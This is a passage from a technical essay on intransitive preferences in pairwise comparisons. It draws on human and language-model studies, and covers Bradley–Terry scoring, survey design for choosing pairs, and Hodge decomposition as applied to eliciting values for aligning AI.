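The hypothesis is permissive, since it allows any mixture of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of circular preferences might fit the same data. When asked how he had chosen, one of Tversky's students described the rule almost exactly. He said he took the higher prize when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. A few people probably do choose this way. But circular preferences now have to be demonstrated, so a developer who sees a cycle should not assume that the respondents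 hold circular views. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* makes the same point about language models, whose repeated choices can form cycles because they draw on several consistent orderings.

The statistical model in that 2026 paper can recover the separate orderings from the pooled choices, but nobody can do this for a person who has answered each question only once, as people do in a values survey. In *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*, Rubinstein and Segal (2011) calculated how often such a person would produce a cycle. If the person draws a new ranking for every comparison, the chance of a cycle on any three options is at most 1 in 3, and the adviser who meets her student on three different days reaches that maximum. If the person instead imagines one possible outcome of each option and picks the option with the better one, the chance is at most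 8 in 27, or about 30 percent, and for many sets of options it is far lower. People without settled preferences can therefore produce few cycles, so a small number of cycles is weak evidence that preferences are settled.

If each of May's 62 students had answered each of the three questions independently, with the same odds as the class as a whole, about 19 would have formed a cycle in the direction that May found, and about one in the opposite direction. The actual numbers were 17 and none. The cycles may have come from a rule about counting advantages, but they could equally have come from students who were unsure and would have answered differently a week later.

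### A base rate from rankings of motives

Two studies of students' motives come closer to a values survey, because participants compared short written statements, not gambles, and answered each question once. Tyumeneva and Vergeles (2021), in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, asked 250 university students which of two reasons for going to university mattered more to them. Three of the nine reasons were about interest in the subject, three about practical benefits and three about social life. Each student compared reasons of different kinds, which gave 27 triples. Five percent of all the students' triples were circular.

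About 60 percent of the students had no cycles, while one had them on 44 percent of triples. Differences between people accounted for about 55 percent of the variation, and no particular set of statements stood out as the cause. Tyumeneva and Vergeles then gave the questionnaire to 94 other students with an extra option, "equally important". If forced choices between equal motives had caused the cycles, this should have removed most of them, but the rate only fell to 4 percent. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because the extra option made violations more likely by chance. With three possible answers to each question, 14 of the 27 possible patterns violate transitivity, so random answers would have failed 52 percent of the time rather than 25. The students who violated transitivity also used the new option most. They seem to have found the motives hard to separate and to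 have been unsure whether to call one more important or both equal.

In a follow-up, *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, Tyumeneva, Sudorgina and colleagues (2022) replaced the social reasons with statements that expressed a lack of motivation, such as no longer knowing why one attends. They kept the "equally important" option. Of 2,223 triples, 178 (8 percent) were circular, and these came from 80 of the 247 students. The same students also compared themselves, their mother and their best friend by age, height and weight. Most people know the correct answers to those comparisons, but 2.6 percent of the triples were still circular, even after the researchers had removed five students who said they were as old as their mothers or older.

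The paper describes 27 triples per student, which would make 6,669 for 247 students, but its stated total is 2,223, or nine per student. If the 178 cycles came from 6,669 triples, the rate would be 2.7 percent, no higher than for age, height and weight. The stated rate of 8 percent is probably right, because it matches the stated total and other studies have found rates of 5 to 8 percent.

The follow-up also suggests that cycles can come from how people interpret the statements, a problem that a values survey would share. When Tyumeneva and colleagues asked the students to sort the statements by kind of motive, 93 of them put at least one statement in a category the researchers had not intended. These students were more likely to produce cycles or to call motives equal. Someone who reads a statement in an unusual way may also read it differently from one comparison to the next. Values cards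 ought to reduce this problem because they are longer and more specific than one-line motives, but participants in a values survey usually read cards based on someone else's interview.

These rates are only a rough guide to judgments of wisdom. A student comparing two motives in their own life may know the answer well, but it is harder to judge whether a stranger in a story became wiser. The values are also likely to be close together, because the software picks stories near the participant's own value. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, expected more cycles when people choose between pictures of similar appeal, for much the same reason. Both points suggest a rate above 8 percent for "wiser than" judgments, though nobody has measured it.

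### Moral judgments

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, an abstract for a mathematical psychology conference, reports the most direct test, a small study of whether 28 people's moral preferences were transitive. It used the same kind of reasoning as the work on gambles. Everyone's choices were compatible with a mixture of transitive rankings. They were also compatible with a single transitive preference plus errors, but only if the errors could be frequent; a version with tighter limits on the error rate fitted poorly. People who err that often will produce cycles when they answer each question once, whatever their underlying ranking. The abstract also describes "extreme heterogeneity" between people, which is what allows majority preferences to form cycles even when each person's preferences are consistent.

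*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) tested consistency in a harder dilemma. Country A is certain to win a war against country B and must decide how to end it. If it bombs no civilians, 6 million conscripted soldiers will die. If it kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. Options in between save about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. Participants said what was morally right in 21 versions, which varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved for each civilian killed.

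Many people chose a compromise, and their judgments satisfied a standard from economics called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, which rules out chains of judgments that come back to their start. Someone who picks solution P when Q is available has in effect judged P at least as right as Q. If they also pick Q in another version where R is available, the axiom forbids them to pick R in a version that offers a way to save more civilians *and* more soldiers than P. These people avoided such chains across 21 versions, even though they had never thought about this war before.

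The task, however, made it unusually easy to be consistent. It involved only two goods, both counted in lives, and every version concerned the same war. Guzmán and colleagues suggest that people build a temporary scale of rightness for each situation, with weights that depend on details such as whether the civilians supported the war, and then discard it. If so, a person could judge consistently within one dilemma and still form a cycle across three stories that each bring out a different detail. Such a cycle would be an instance of the hidden change of context in the list of readings.

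Other experiments find the kind of shortcut that Tversky exploited. Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2019), in *Similarity and the trustworthiness of distributive judgements*, asked people whether to save more people from a smaller harm or fewer people from a greater one. About two-fifths relied on similarity, so when the harms looked alike but the numbers did not, they ignored the difference in harm and saved the greater number. Their choices fitted none of the standard theories of justice. This suggests that the shortcut Voorhoeve blamed for the headache intuitions also affects the moral judgments of at least a large minority of people.

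People's moral choices can also depend on options they reject. *Ethical choice reversals* (Hao and Lewis, 2024) describes experiments in which participants chose between rescue plans after a natural disaster. Two of the plans were hard to rank, because one offered a better chance of success and the other would save more people. A third plan drew participants toward whichever of these two was plainly better than it. The pattern was almost the same as in an older study of gambles. This effect is not a cycle, and a survey that shows two values at a time avoids its simplest form. But it is further evidence that people construct some moral rankings while answering, using whatever options they are shown.

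### Cycles in group majorities

Even if individuals' comparisons rarely form cycles, majority comparisons may form them often. The cycle in the running example could have arisen even if all 20 people had ranked A, B and C consistently. Suppose six people ranked them A, B, C from wisest to least wise, six ranked them B, C, A, five ranked them C, A, B, and three ranked them A, C, B. Then A would beat B by 14 to 6, B would beat C by 12 to 8, and C would beat A by 11 to 9, as in the table.

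The cycle in May's class had a different source, the 17 students whose own answers were circular. Without them, Y beats X by 23 to 22, Y beats Z by 40 to 5, and X beats Z by 29 to 16, so the order is Y, X, Z. The totals alone give only a slight hint of this. Sixty-two consistent students could have cast at most 124 votes in the direction of the cycle, and the class cast 129. Nobody could have told from that small excess that more than a quarter of the students had given circular answers. A developer who keeps only the majorities, or even the vote counts, loses the information that would distinguish this case from the running example.

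Elections give some idea of how often majorities form cycles. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Van Deemen, 2014) collected studies covering 265 elections and found cycles in 25 of them, or 9.4 percent. That rate may be too high, since researchers who find a cycle have more reason to publish than those who don't. Elections may also be a poor guide to values. Voters often place candidates on a line from left to right and prefer those nearer to themselves, and majorities cannot form a cycle when everyone does this with the same line. People have no such common line for values about how to advise a frightened teenager or motivate a bored child.

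Proofs that cycles should be common in people's comparisons of language models' answers are easier to find than counts of actual cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if labelers' rankings are random enough, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. It cites a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that majority preferences sometimes form cycles in practice.

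*Beyond Arrow* (2026) examined results on MMLU, a test of language models with questions in 57 subjects, and treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters ranking the models. It found cycles in 51 of the subjects. This result doesn't show how often people's comparisons form cycles, because speed and accuracy are different goods and there is no reason to expect them to rank models the same way. The search also covered every set of three measures and every set of three models, and counted a subject as cyclic if it found a single cycle, a standard that is easy to meet when there are many triples to search. A rate per triple, like the 8 percent for motives, is much easier to interpret than a report that some cycle exists.

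### What one cycle in 100 arrows means

By contrast, Klingefjord and colleagues reported only one small cycle in a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, and took this as a sign that the graph was coherent. They did not compare it with the number of cycles expected by chance. The comparison below is a rough calculation from their totals for values and arrows, not a result of their study.

Imagine scattering 100 arrows at random over the 3,570 pairs of values. A set of 85 values contains 98,770 triples. A given triple has arrows on all three of its pairs with probability

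(100/3,570) × (99/3,569) × (98/3,568),

or about 1 in 47,000. The graph should therefore contain about 2.1 closed triangles. If the arrows also point in random directions, a quarter of the triangles are cycles, which makes about 0.5 cycles of three values. The same method gives about 0.4 cycles of four values. So a graph with no coherence at all would have about one small cycle on average, and that is how many the researchers found.

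A graph with so few arrows has almost no opportunity to contain a cycle, so the absence of cycles tells us little. The calculation does not show that the participants answered at random. Its result also depends on where the arrows fall. GPT-4 grouped the values by theme before it wrote stories about them, so two values that both had an arrow to a third were more likely than a random pair to have an arrow between them. The next table shows how much this could change the result if the arrows fell only within groups of equal size.

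| Where the 100 arrows can fall | Closed triangles expected | Three-value cycles expected with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere among the 85 values | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Within 5 groups of 17 values | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| Within 17 groups of 5 values | 34.2 | 8.5 |

A single cycle would be good evidence of order in the last row, since one cycle in 34 triangles is a rate of 3 percent, lower than the rate for motives. In the first row, one cycle in two triangles would be no evidence of order. Contexts lower these figures, because three arrows form a genuine cycle only if they share a context. If the arrows were spread evenly over three contexts, without regard to theme, only about one triangle in nine would have all its arrows in the same context, and the expected number of cycles in the first row would drop from 0.5 to 0.06. Anyone with the full graph could settle the matter by counting the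 closed triangles within each context.

Participants' consistency would not fully explain a low rate of cycles per triangle, because GPT-4 chose the direction of each story. If GPT-4's choices reflected a roughly consistent standard of wisdom, most of the arrows would line up even if participants went along with any well-told story. The researchers also left out conflicts they could not resolve, which happened about 4 percent of the time. To the extent that they followed the 2023 policy of drawing no arrows that would form cycles, the number of cycles in the finished graph reflects that policy.

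Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some transitivity when they let votes build on one another. They say the assumption seems to hold for at least one "step", because most participants accepted their own value's place between a wiser neighbour and a less wise one. But participants could accept both of those comparisons and still reject the conclusion that the first neighbour is wiser than the second. To test transitivity, the researchers would have had to leave out the participant's own value and ask whether someone who moved directly from the less wise neighbour to the wiser one had become wiser. That would take one more story per participant and would create the closed triangles that the graph lacks.

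## Choosing which pairs of values to compare

The moral graph had almost no closed triangles because its 100 arrows joined so few of the 3,570 possible pairs. *Coverage* means both the share of possible pairs that people have compared and how evenly the comparisons are spread across the values. Poor coverage hides cycles and weakens every later step. A Bradley–Terry score may be based on comparisons with only a few weak opponents, PageRank can pass support only along existing arrows, and many rules for picking a winner need a result for every pair.

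The trial collected at most 1,500 answers, too few to put even one vote on half of the pairs, so no design could have covered the pairs well. Joining 85 values into a single network takes at least 84 arrows, so 100 arrows leave only 16 to spare. If the arrows were placed at random, seven or eight values would have none. Klingefjord and colleagues also pick winners separately for each context, which divides the arrows further. If the 100 arrows fell evenly into just three contexts, each context would have about 33, enough to join at most 34 values.

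### When scores exist

Two values are connected if a chain of comparisons links them. Without such a chain, the votes give no evidence about which is wiser. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if nobody compares items across two groups, more data within the groups cannot settle how items in one rank against items in the other.

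The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn comparisons into scores, needs more than connection. It gives each value a score s and sets the chance that A beats B at

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

The best-fitting scores are those that make the recorded votes most probable. In 1957 L. R. Ford Jr. showed that finite best-fitting scores exist exactly when, however the values are split into two groups, some value in each group has won at least once against a value in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every value to every other value.

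*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives a small example where this fails. A beats B in all five of their comparisons. If p is A's chance of winning, the probability of this record is p<sup>5</sup>, which is highest at p = 1. The model can reach p = 1 only if A's score is infinitely far above B's. That would mean nobody will ever prefer B, which five votes are not enough to show.

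A "win" here is a single vote. The running example meets Ford's condition because even D, which loses to every other value, won 16 of its 60 votes. But if a developer kept only the majority results, D would have no wins and its score would fall to minus infinity. Any moral graph without cycles also fails, because Ford's condition requires a chain of wins from each value to every other and back, which is a cycle. A developer who removes the cycles and then wants Bradley–Terry scores has to compute them from the individual votes.

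Those votes may not help if every story about a pair describes a change from the same old value to the same new one. A "no" is not clearly a win for the old value, so a developer may count only the yeses, and then the old value can never win.

### What a prior adds

The usual repair is to add a little invented evidence that pulls the scores together. Glickman describes two versions. In the first, every pair of values gets δ extra wins in each direction, where δ can be a fraction. The developer can set δ by deciding how likely a second win should be after a single win and no other information. If the answer is q, then

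δ = (1 − q) / (2q − 1).

When q is 75 percent, δ is 0.5, and A's five straight wins give it a 5.5 in 6 chance of winning again, or 92 percent. When q is 99 percent, δ is 1/98, and the chance is 99.8 percent.

The second version gives every value a win and a loss against a phantom opponent whose score is fixed at zero. If these count as one full win and one full loss, A's chance of beating B is exactly 90 percent. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, derives the same correction by assuming that, before any votes come in, a value's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

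These repairs always produce scores, even for groups of values that nobody has compared with each other. The phantom keeps each separate group's average score near zero, so a group of shallow values and a group of wise ones would average about the same, and the best shallow value could outrank most of the wise ones. Readers could not tell from the scores alone that the order between the groups came from the prior.

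Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, instead sort the pairs by what the votes can support. If chains of wins connect two values in both directions, the model can estimate the probability that one beats the other. If the chains run in only one direction, its best estimate is that the value on the winning end always wins. If no chain connects them, the votes don't determine the probability. A developer could publish this classification beside the scores so readers know which comparisons rest on votes.

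### Why cycles raise the price

If A beats B and B beats C, a developer who assumes transitivity doesn't need to ask about A and C. Sorting methods rely on this to make fewer comparisons. One such method starts with two values in order and adds the rest one at a time. It compares each new value with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until it finds the right place. For 85 values this takes at most 468 comparisons, or 13 percent of the pairs.

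If the majorities contain a cycle, the result depends on the order of the questions. Suppose a developer sorts A, B and C from the running example by comparing two of them and then comparing the third with the loser:

- Starting with A and B gives the order A, B, C.
- Starting with B and C gives B, C, A.
- Starting with C and A gives C, A, B.

Each time, the developer infers the third result incorrectly. Any of the three values can rank first, depending on the order of the comparisons, but D always ranks last. The developer never asks a question whose answer can be inferred, so the records contain no cycles. The absence of cycles in comparisons collected this way is therefore no evidence that the judgments are transitive.

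Noisy answers increase the number of comparisons needed to rank n items, but that number still grows only about as fast as n log n if a true order exists and the items are not too close together. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) treats a true order as necessary for the problem to make sense. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) reports that, without any such assumption, finding the best item and ranking all the items each take on the order of n² comparisons.

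Assuming a mild form of transitivity may not be enough to reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that researchers can estimate the win probabilities well under *strong stochastic transitivity*, which says that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A beats C at least as often as either of those happens. Researchers can't get meaningful estimates if the only requirement is that A beats C more than half the time. The running example doesn't meet even this weaker requirement.

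*Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2018) counts how many pairs one must compare when each comparison reveals the true majority winner. Checking for a Condorcet winner takes few comparisons. A knockout among 85 values takes 84 comparisons and leaves one candidate, which then has to face the values it has not yet met. The best method needs at most 162 comparisons in total.

Finding the values with the most wins can take all 3,570 comparisons. Dey's proof uses a tournament in which every value wins exactly half its comparisons, so all of them tie for first. Reversing any one result would break the tie, so no pair can be skipped. In the smallest example, A beats B and B beats C, and without comparing C and A, we can't tell whether A is the sole winner or all three tie. Several other tournament solutions also need on the order of n² comparisons for n values in the worst case.

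A small *top cycle* greatly reduces the number of questions needed. The top cycle is the smallest group of values whose members all beat everything outside it, which in the running example is A, B and C. Dey's method compares values in small groups and drops any that lose too often to be in the top cycle. If the top cycle has at most k of the n values, the method needs at most on the order of nk log n questions.

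For k = 3, the procedure is simple enough to do by hand. Each member of a three-value top cycle loses exactly once, so any value with two or more losses can be ruled out. Among any four values, at least one must lose at least twice. The developer can therefore compare four values, drop one that has lost at least twice, bring in the next, and repeat. This takes 6 comparisons for the first four values and 3 for each of the other 81, a total of 249. The developer won't know in advance that the top cycle is this small, but can check whether the three remaining values each beat the other 82, which takes at most 246 more comparisons.

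The table converts these counts into people, assuming 20 votes on each pair and three stories per participant.

| Aim, with 85 values | Assumption | Pairs needed at most | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Condorcet winner or show there is none | None | 162 | 1,080 |
| Find the top cycle | It has no more than 3 members | 249 | 1,660 |
| Rank every value | No cycles | 468 | 3,120 |
| Find the values with the most wins | None | 3,570 | 23,800 |

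These figures are optimistic, because 20 votes often don't show the true majority on a close pair. All but the last also require the developer to run the survey in rounds, since each result determines the next question.

### Ways of choosing pairs

Choosing pairs at random favours no value and no theory about which values belong together. If the developer also picks some triples at random and asks about all three sides, the share of cycles among them is a fair estimate of the share among all triples. But it takes about 300 random pairs to have a 95 percent chance of connecting all 85 values, while 84 well-chosen pairs are enough. Many random pairs also combine values that have little in common, such as one about a child's homework and one about describing weapons. Forcing a choice between such values can produce cycles that come only from parity.

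Moral Graph Elicitation paired values by theme, which makes the questions easier to understand but can split the graph into disconnected parts. The "Religious Adherence" card, for example, ended up in a religious branch of the graph, where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". A value can win its branch without being compared with the winner of another branch. Pairing by theme also affects who votes. Because participants read stories close to their own value, votes on religious values probably came mostly from people with similar values. Those voters may have relevant experience, but it also means that the majorities in different branches come from different groups of people.

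An *adaptive* method uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. Research on "dueling bandits", for example, studies how to find a good option by repeatedly choosing two to compare, while limiting the comparisons that involve poor ones. Swiss-system chess tournaments work similarly, pairing players or teams with similar results. *Ranking by pairwise comparisons for Swiss-system tournaments* (Csató, 2015) ranked the 149 teams at the 2010 Chess Olympiad from 810 matches, 7.3 percent of the possible pairs. The matches connected all the teams, directly or indirectly, and five ways of computing the ranking agreed almost perfectly. So sparse data can give a stable ranking, at least where there are real differences in strength.

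Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, used an adaptive scheduler to choose moral comparisons for language models to judge. Each model made about 1,713 choices about which of two people was morally better, from a pool of 229 acts with 26,106 possible pairs. The scheduler picked pairs using Elo ratings, which are scores updated after each comparison. To check whether this procedure distorted the results, the researchers ran it on a simulated judge whose values they knew. They recovered a slope of 0.973, slightly below the true value of 1. Any developer could run the same check, but the simulated judge was perfectly transitive, so the test doesn't show how well such a scheduler works when judgments form cycles.

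An adaptive scheduler might work badly in the running example. Suppose the first votes show B beating D by 19 to 1 and C beating D by 14 to 6. The scheduler would reasonably stop scheduling comparisons with D, and nobody would learn that A beats D by only 11 to 9, which is one of the main reasons to doubt A.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested adaptive questions on simulated people who made moral choices by weighing up several features of each case. As long as a person's weights stayed fixed, two adaptive methods learned them faster than random questions did. The advantage often disappeared when the researchers made the people more realistic:

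- When the person's weights changed after 20 or 30 questions and there were ten features, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the 50-question session. With five features, the better method often recovered.
- When the person used if-then rules but the learner assumed a weighted sum, the adaptive methods gained little or nothing.
- When the person made random slips after weighing up the case, the better method kept its lead. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, it lost the lead in almost every setting.

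These simulations model individuals' choices, not a group's. Every simulated person scored the options before choosing, so none had circular preferences at any one moment. Cycles conflict with the assumption of scores more seriously than the if-then rules do, because no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. An adaptive method that assumes scores will probably do even worse on values that form cycles, although the simulations did not test this.

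Participants can also supply the items. On All Our Ideas, a survey website, people vote between pairs of ideas and can add their own. In Moral Graph Elicitation, the cards come from interviews with participants. This brings in values that the organisers would have missed, but values added late get fewer votes. Suppose the software picks pairs at random and a value is added after 450 of the 500 participants have finished. With 85 values in the pool, it will appear in three or four of the remaining 150 judgments, while a value that was there from the start will have appeared in at least 35 by the end. A developer can stop accepting new values partway through, or show the newer ones more often to compensate.

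### A workable procedure

No single method of choosing pairs is enough, but a developer can combine several methods so that their weaknesses matter less. The following steps apply within one context.

1. **Connect the values with triangles.** Start with two values, and compare each new value with two that are already a pair in the design. For 85 values this takes 167 pairs and creates 83 closed triangles, compared with about two from 100 random arrows. If majorities fell at random, about 21 of the 83 would be cycles. Related values make better questions, but some triangles should bridge different themes. At 20 votes per pair, this takes about 1,100 participants who read three stories each.

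2. **Give each participant a whole triangle.** Three stories are exactly enough to cover its three sides. The developer can then tell circular individuals, like those in May's class, from consistent people who disagree. The trial's data could not show this unless someone happened to receive all three sides.

3. **Ask about each pair in both directions.** Half the readers should see a story about moving from Y to X, and half a story about moving from X to Y. Suppose 15 of 20 approve of the first move and 12 of 20 approve of the second. Either story alone would have produced an arrow, and the arrows would point in opposite directions. Butler and Whelan describe a version of the Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for the advantage of being presented first, and the same term can represent the advantage of being where a story ends. Here the odds of approval are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so being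 the story's destination roughly doubles a value's odds, and X's chance without that advantage is about 59 percent. The calculation treats each "no" as a vote for the old value, so participants also need a way to say that the two are unrelated.

4. **Repeat some pairs with the same people.** Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people in at least three sessions which of two patients should receive a kidney. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often on harder choices. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions so that people would not recognise the repeats. In a survey of values, a fourth story for some participants, preferably on another day, would give a similar estimate of how often answers change.

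5. **Spend the remaining votes on the leaders.** At this stage an adaptive method is useful, because the earlier steps have already provided a record that does not depend on its assumptions. The leading values should meet one another, including leaders from different themes, and then the lower-ranked values they have not yet faced.

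## Telling real cycles from noise

The people who happened to answer may produce a cycle even if the wider population's judgments don't form one. In the running example, the cycle depends on C's 11–9 win over A. Suppose 55 percent of the population actually judge A wiser than C. Twenty randomly chosen people would still give C a majority about a quarter of the time. If A beats B and B beats C in both the sample and the population, that majority creates a cycle that doesn't exist in the population.

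The uncertainty is just as large if one starts from the votes. The 95 percent confidence interval for C's true share against A runs from 34 to 74 percent. If every share was equally likely before the vote, there is a 67 percent chance that most of the population favours C over A. The same calculation gives 96 percent for A over B and 81 percent for B over C. The cycle is real only if all three majorities are real. The chance of that is 52 percent if the three votes are independent.

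### Weak and strong transitivity

Since the data are shares of people, a test needs a definition of transitivity for probabilities. Write p(X, Y) for the share who judge X wiser than Y, and suppose that p(X, Y) and p(Y, Z) are both at least one half. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three standard conditions:

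- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires p(X, Z) to be at least one half.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least the smaller of p(X, Y) and p(Y, Z).
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least the larger of the two.

If the weak condition holds everywhere, the majorities form a ranking, possibly with ties. The strong condition holds whenever each value has a single score and the chance of winning depends on the score difference, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Votes can break the strong condition but meet the weak one, in which case no set of such scores fits them, but the majorities still form a ranking.

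Both kinds of failure occur in the running example. A, B and C break the weak condition. A, B and D satisfy it, because A beats B, B beats D and A beats D, but they break the moderate and strong conditions. A beats B with 70 percent and B beats D with 95 percent, so A should beat D with at least 70 percent under the moderate condition and at least 95 percent under the strong one, but A beats D with only 55 percent. The other two triples satisfy all three conditions.

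The oldest measure of intransitivity ignores these percentages. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting *circular triads*, the triples whose three results form a cycle. In any other triple, exactly one value beats both of the others. A value with w wins is that value in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so for n values

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2.

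In the example, A, B and C have two wins each and D has none, which gives 4 − 3 = 1 circular triad. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would also produce one on average. The count is fragile because it treats an 11–9 majority the same as a 19–1 majority. Changing two answers on C versus A would lower it to zero, and changing two on A versus D would raise it to two, the maximum for four values.

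### Splitting the margins into a ranking and a remainder

A method that uses the sizes of the majorities comes from Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. It gives each value a score s, chosen so that the score differences come as close as possible to the observed margins. More exactly, the scores minimise the sum, over all compared pairs, of

(votes on the pair) × (margin − (s<sub>X</sub> − s<sub>Y</sub>))².

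The score differences are the ranking part of the data, and the remainder is the cyclic part. This split is called the *Hodge decomposition*. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the original margins.

When every pair has the same number of votes, the scores can be computed without special software. Each margin is the difference in votes divided by the 20 votes cast, so A's 14–6 win over B gives A a margin of 0.4. A value's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of values, which for A is (0.4 − 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.10. B scores 0.175, C scores 0.075 and D scores −0.35.

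| Pair | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | −0.075 | 0.475 |
| B over C | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| C over A | 0.10 | −0.025 | 0.125 |
| A over D | 0.10 | 0.450 | −0.350 |
| B over D | 0.90 | 0.525 | 0.375 |
| C over D | 0.40 | 0.425 | −0.025 |
| Sum of squares | 1.190 | 0.675 | 0.515 |

The cyclic part is 0.515 of 1.190, or about 43 percent. Jiang and colleagues call its size a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. The larger it is, the less well any set of scores can summarise the votes.

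The name "cyclic part" is misleading, though, since most of it can come from triples that contain no cycle. The *curl* of a triangle is the sum of the margins on the way round it. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, and going from A to B to D and back gives 0.4 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.2. The other two triangles have curls of 0.2 and −0.3. When every pair has the same number of votes, the squared curls add up to n times the cyclic sum of squares, which here is (0.49 + 1.44 + 0.04 + 0.09)/4 = 0.515. The triangle of A, B and D supplies 70 percent of this total although it has no cycle, while the real cycle of A, B and C supplies 24 percent.

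The choice of scale could account for some of the cyclic part. Score differences that matched A's margin over B and B's margin over D would put A's margin over D at 1.3, but no margin can exceed 1. Jiang and colleagues also allow margins in log odds, which have no upper limit, and on that scale the cyclic part of the example is still 44 percent.

Noise also adds to the cyclic part. If every vote on n values were a coin toss, on average (n − 2)/n of the total squared margin would be cyclic, which is half for four values and 98 percent for 85. A developer can therefore learn very little from the percentage alone. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) provides a baseline for comparison. If every pair has m votes, then as the number of values grows, the average squared remainder per pair approaches the true cyclic part plus σ²/m, where σ² is the variance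 of a single vote. This noise term shrinks with more votes per pair but not with more values.

In the running example, noise alone would produce a cyclic sum of squares of about 0.13, well below the observed 0.515. If the votes came from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, a standard test of fit would show a mismatch this large only about 6 times in 1,000. This is good evidence that a single set of scores does not fit the votes, but it does not prove that A, B and C form a cycle, which is only slightly more likely than not.

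Okahara and colleagues estimate the transitive and cyclic parts together by adding a cyclic part to the Bradley–Terry model. Their prior keeps the cyclic part near zero unless the votes support a larger one. The output includes the probability that each of the three transitivity conditions holds, and a ranking in blocks that separates items only where the evidence is strong enough. This is more useful to a developer than a test that only rejects transitivity, because the developer may be able to rank a value like D below the others without ordering the rest.

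When some pairs haven't been compared, the results can be inconsistent even if no triangle shows it. Suppose people have compared P with Q, Q with R, R with S and S with P, but neither P with R nor Q with S. The four results can form a cycle although there is no closed triangle. Jiang and colleagues call this component *harmonic*, and it could be most of the cyclic part on a sparse moral graph. If the American trial's 100 arrows joined all 85 values into one network, it would have 16 independent loops, but random placement would produce only about two closed triangles. With 84 arrows, the network would have no loops. Scores would then reproduce every margin exactly, and, as Singh and Davidov prove, the remainder would be zero and could not reveal a bad fit.

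When the inconsistency is mostly within triangles, it may affect only the order of neighbours in the ranking. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers whose majority preferences form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A ranking of these foods would be reliable between the groups but not within them.

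### One noisy ranking or several consistent ones

Researchers can put the same question to a language model many times, which few survey participants would tolerate. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young used this to test whether one noisy ranking could explain a respondent's cycles. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks had correct answers. One asked which of two US cities has more people, and the other asked which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The third task asked which of two jokes was funnier. The fourth asked which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, using cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that had collected human answers. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task, in both orders and under four versions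 of the instructions.

Their null hypothesis was that every item has one score and that the model chooses by comparing scores after adding independent noise of the same kind to each. All such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, whatever the shape of the noise. The test had three steps:

1. Order the items in each triple by their average win rate. Record how far the first item's win rate against the third falls short of the larger of the other two win rates, and average this shortfall over all triples.
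2. Fit a curve that turns the gap between two items' average win rates into a chance of winning. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve, to see how large a shortfall sampling noise would produce if the null hypothesis were true.

The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers analyzed each version of the instructions and each order separately.

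With this many answers, even a trivial departure is statistically significant. Averaged over triples, the excess shortfall was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine cases, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Rejecting the null hypothesis also does not show that a model's majorities form a cycle, because the hypothesis concerns the strong condition, which A, B and D break without forming one.

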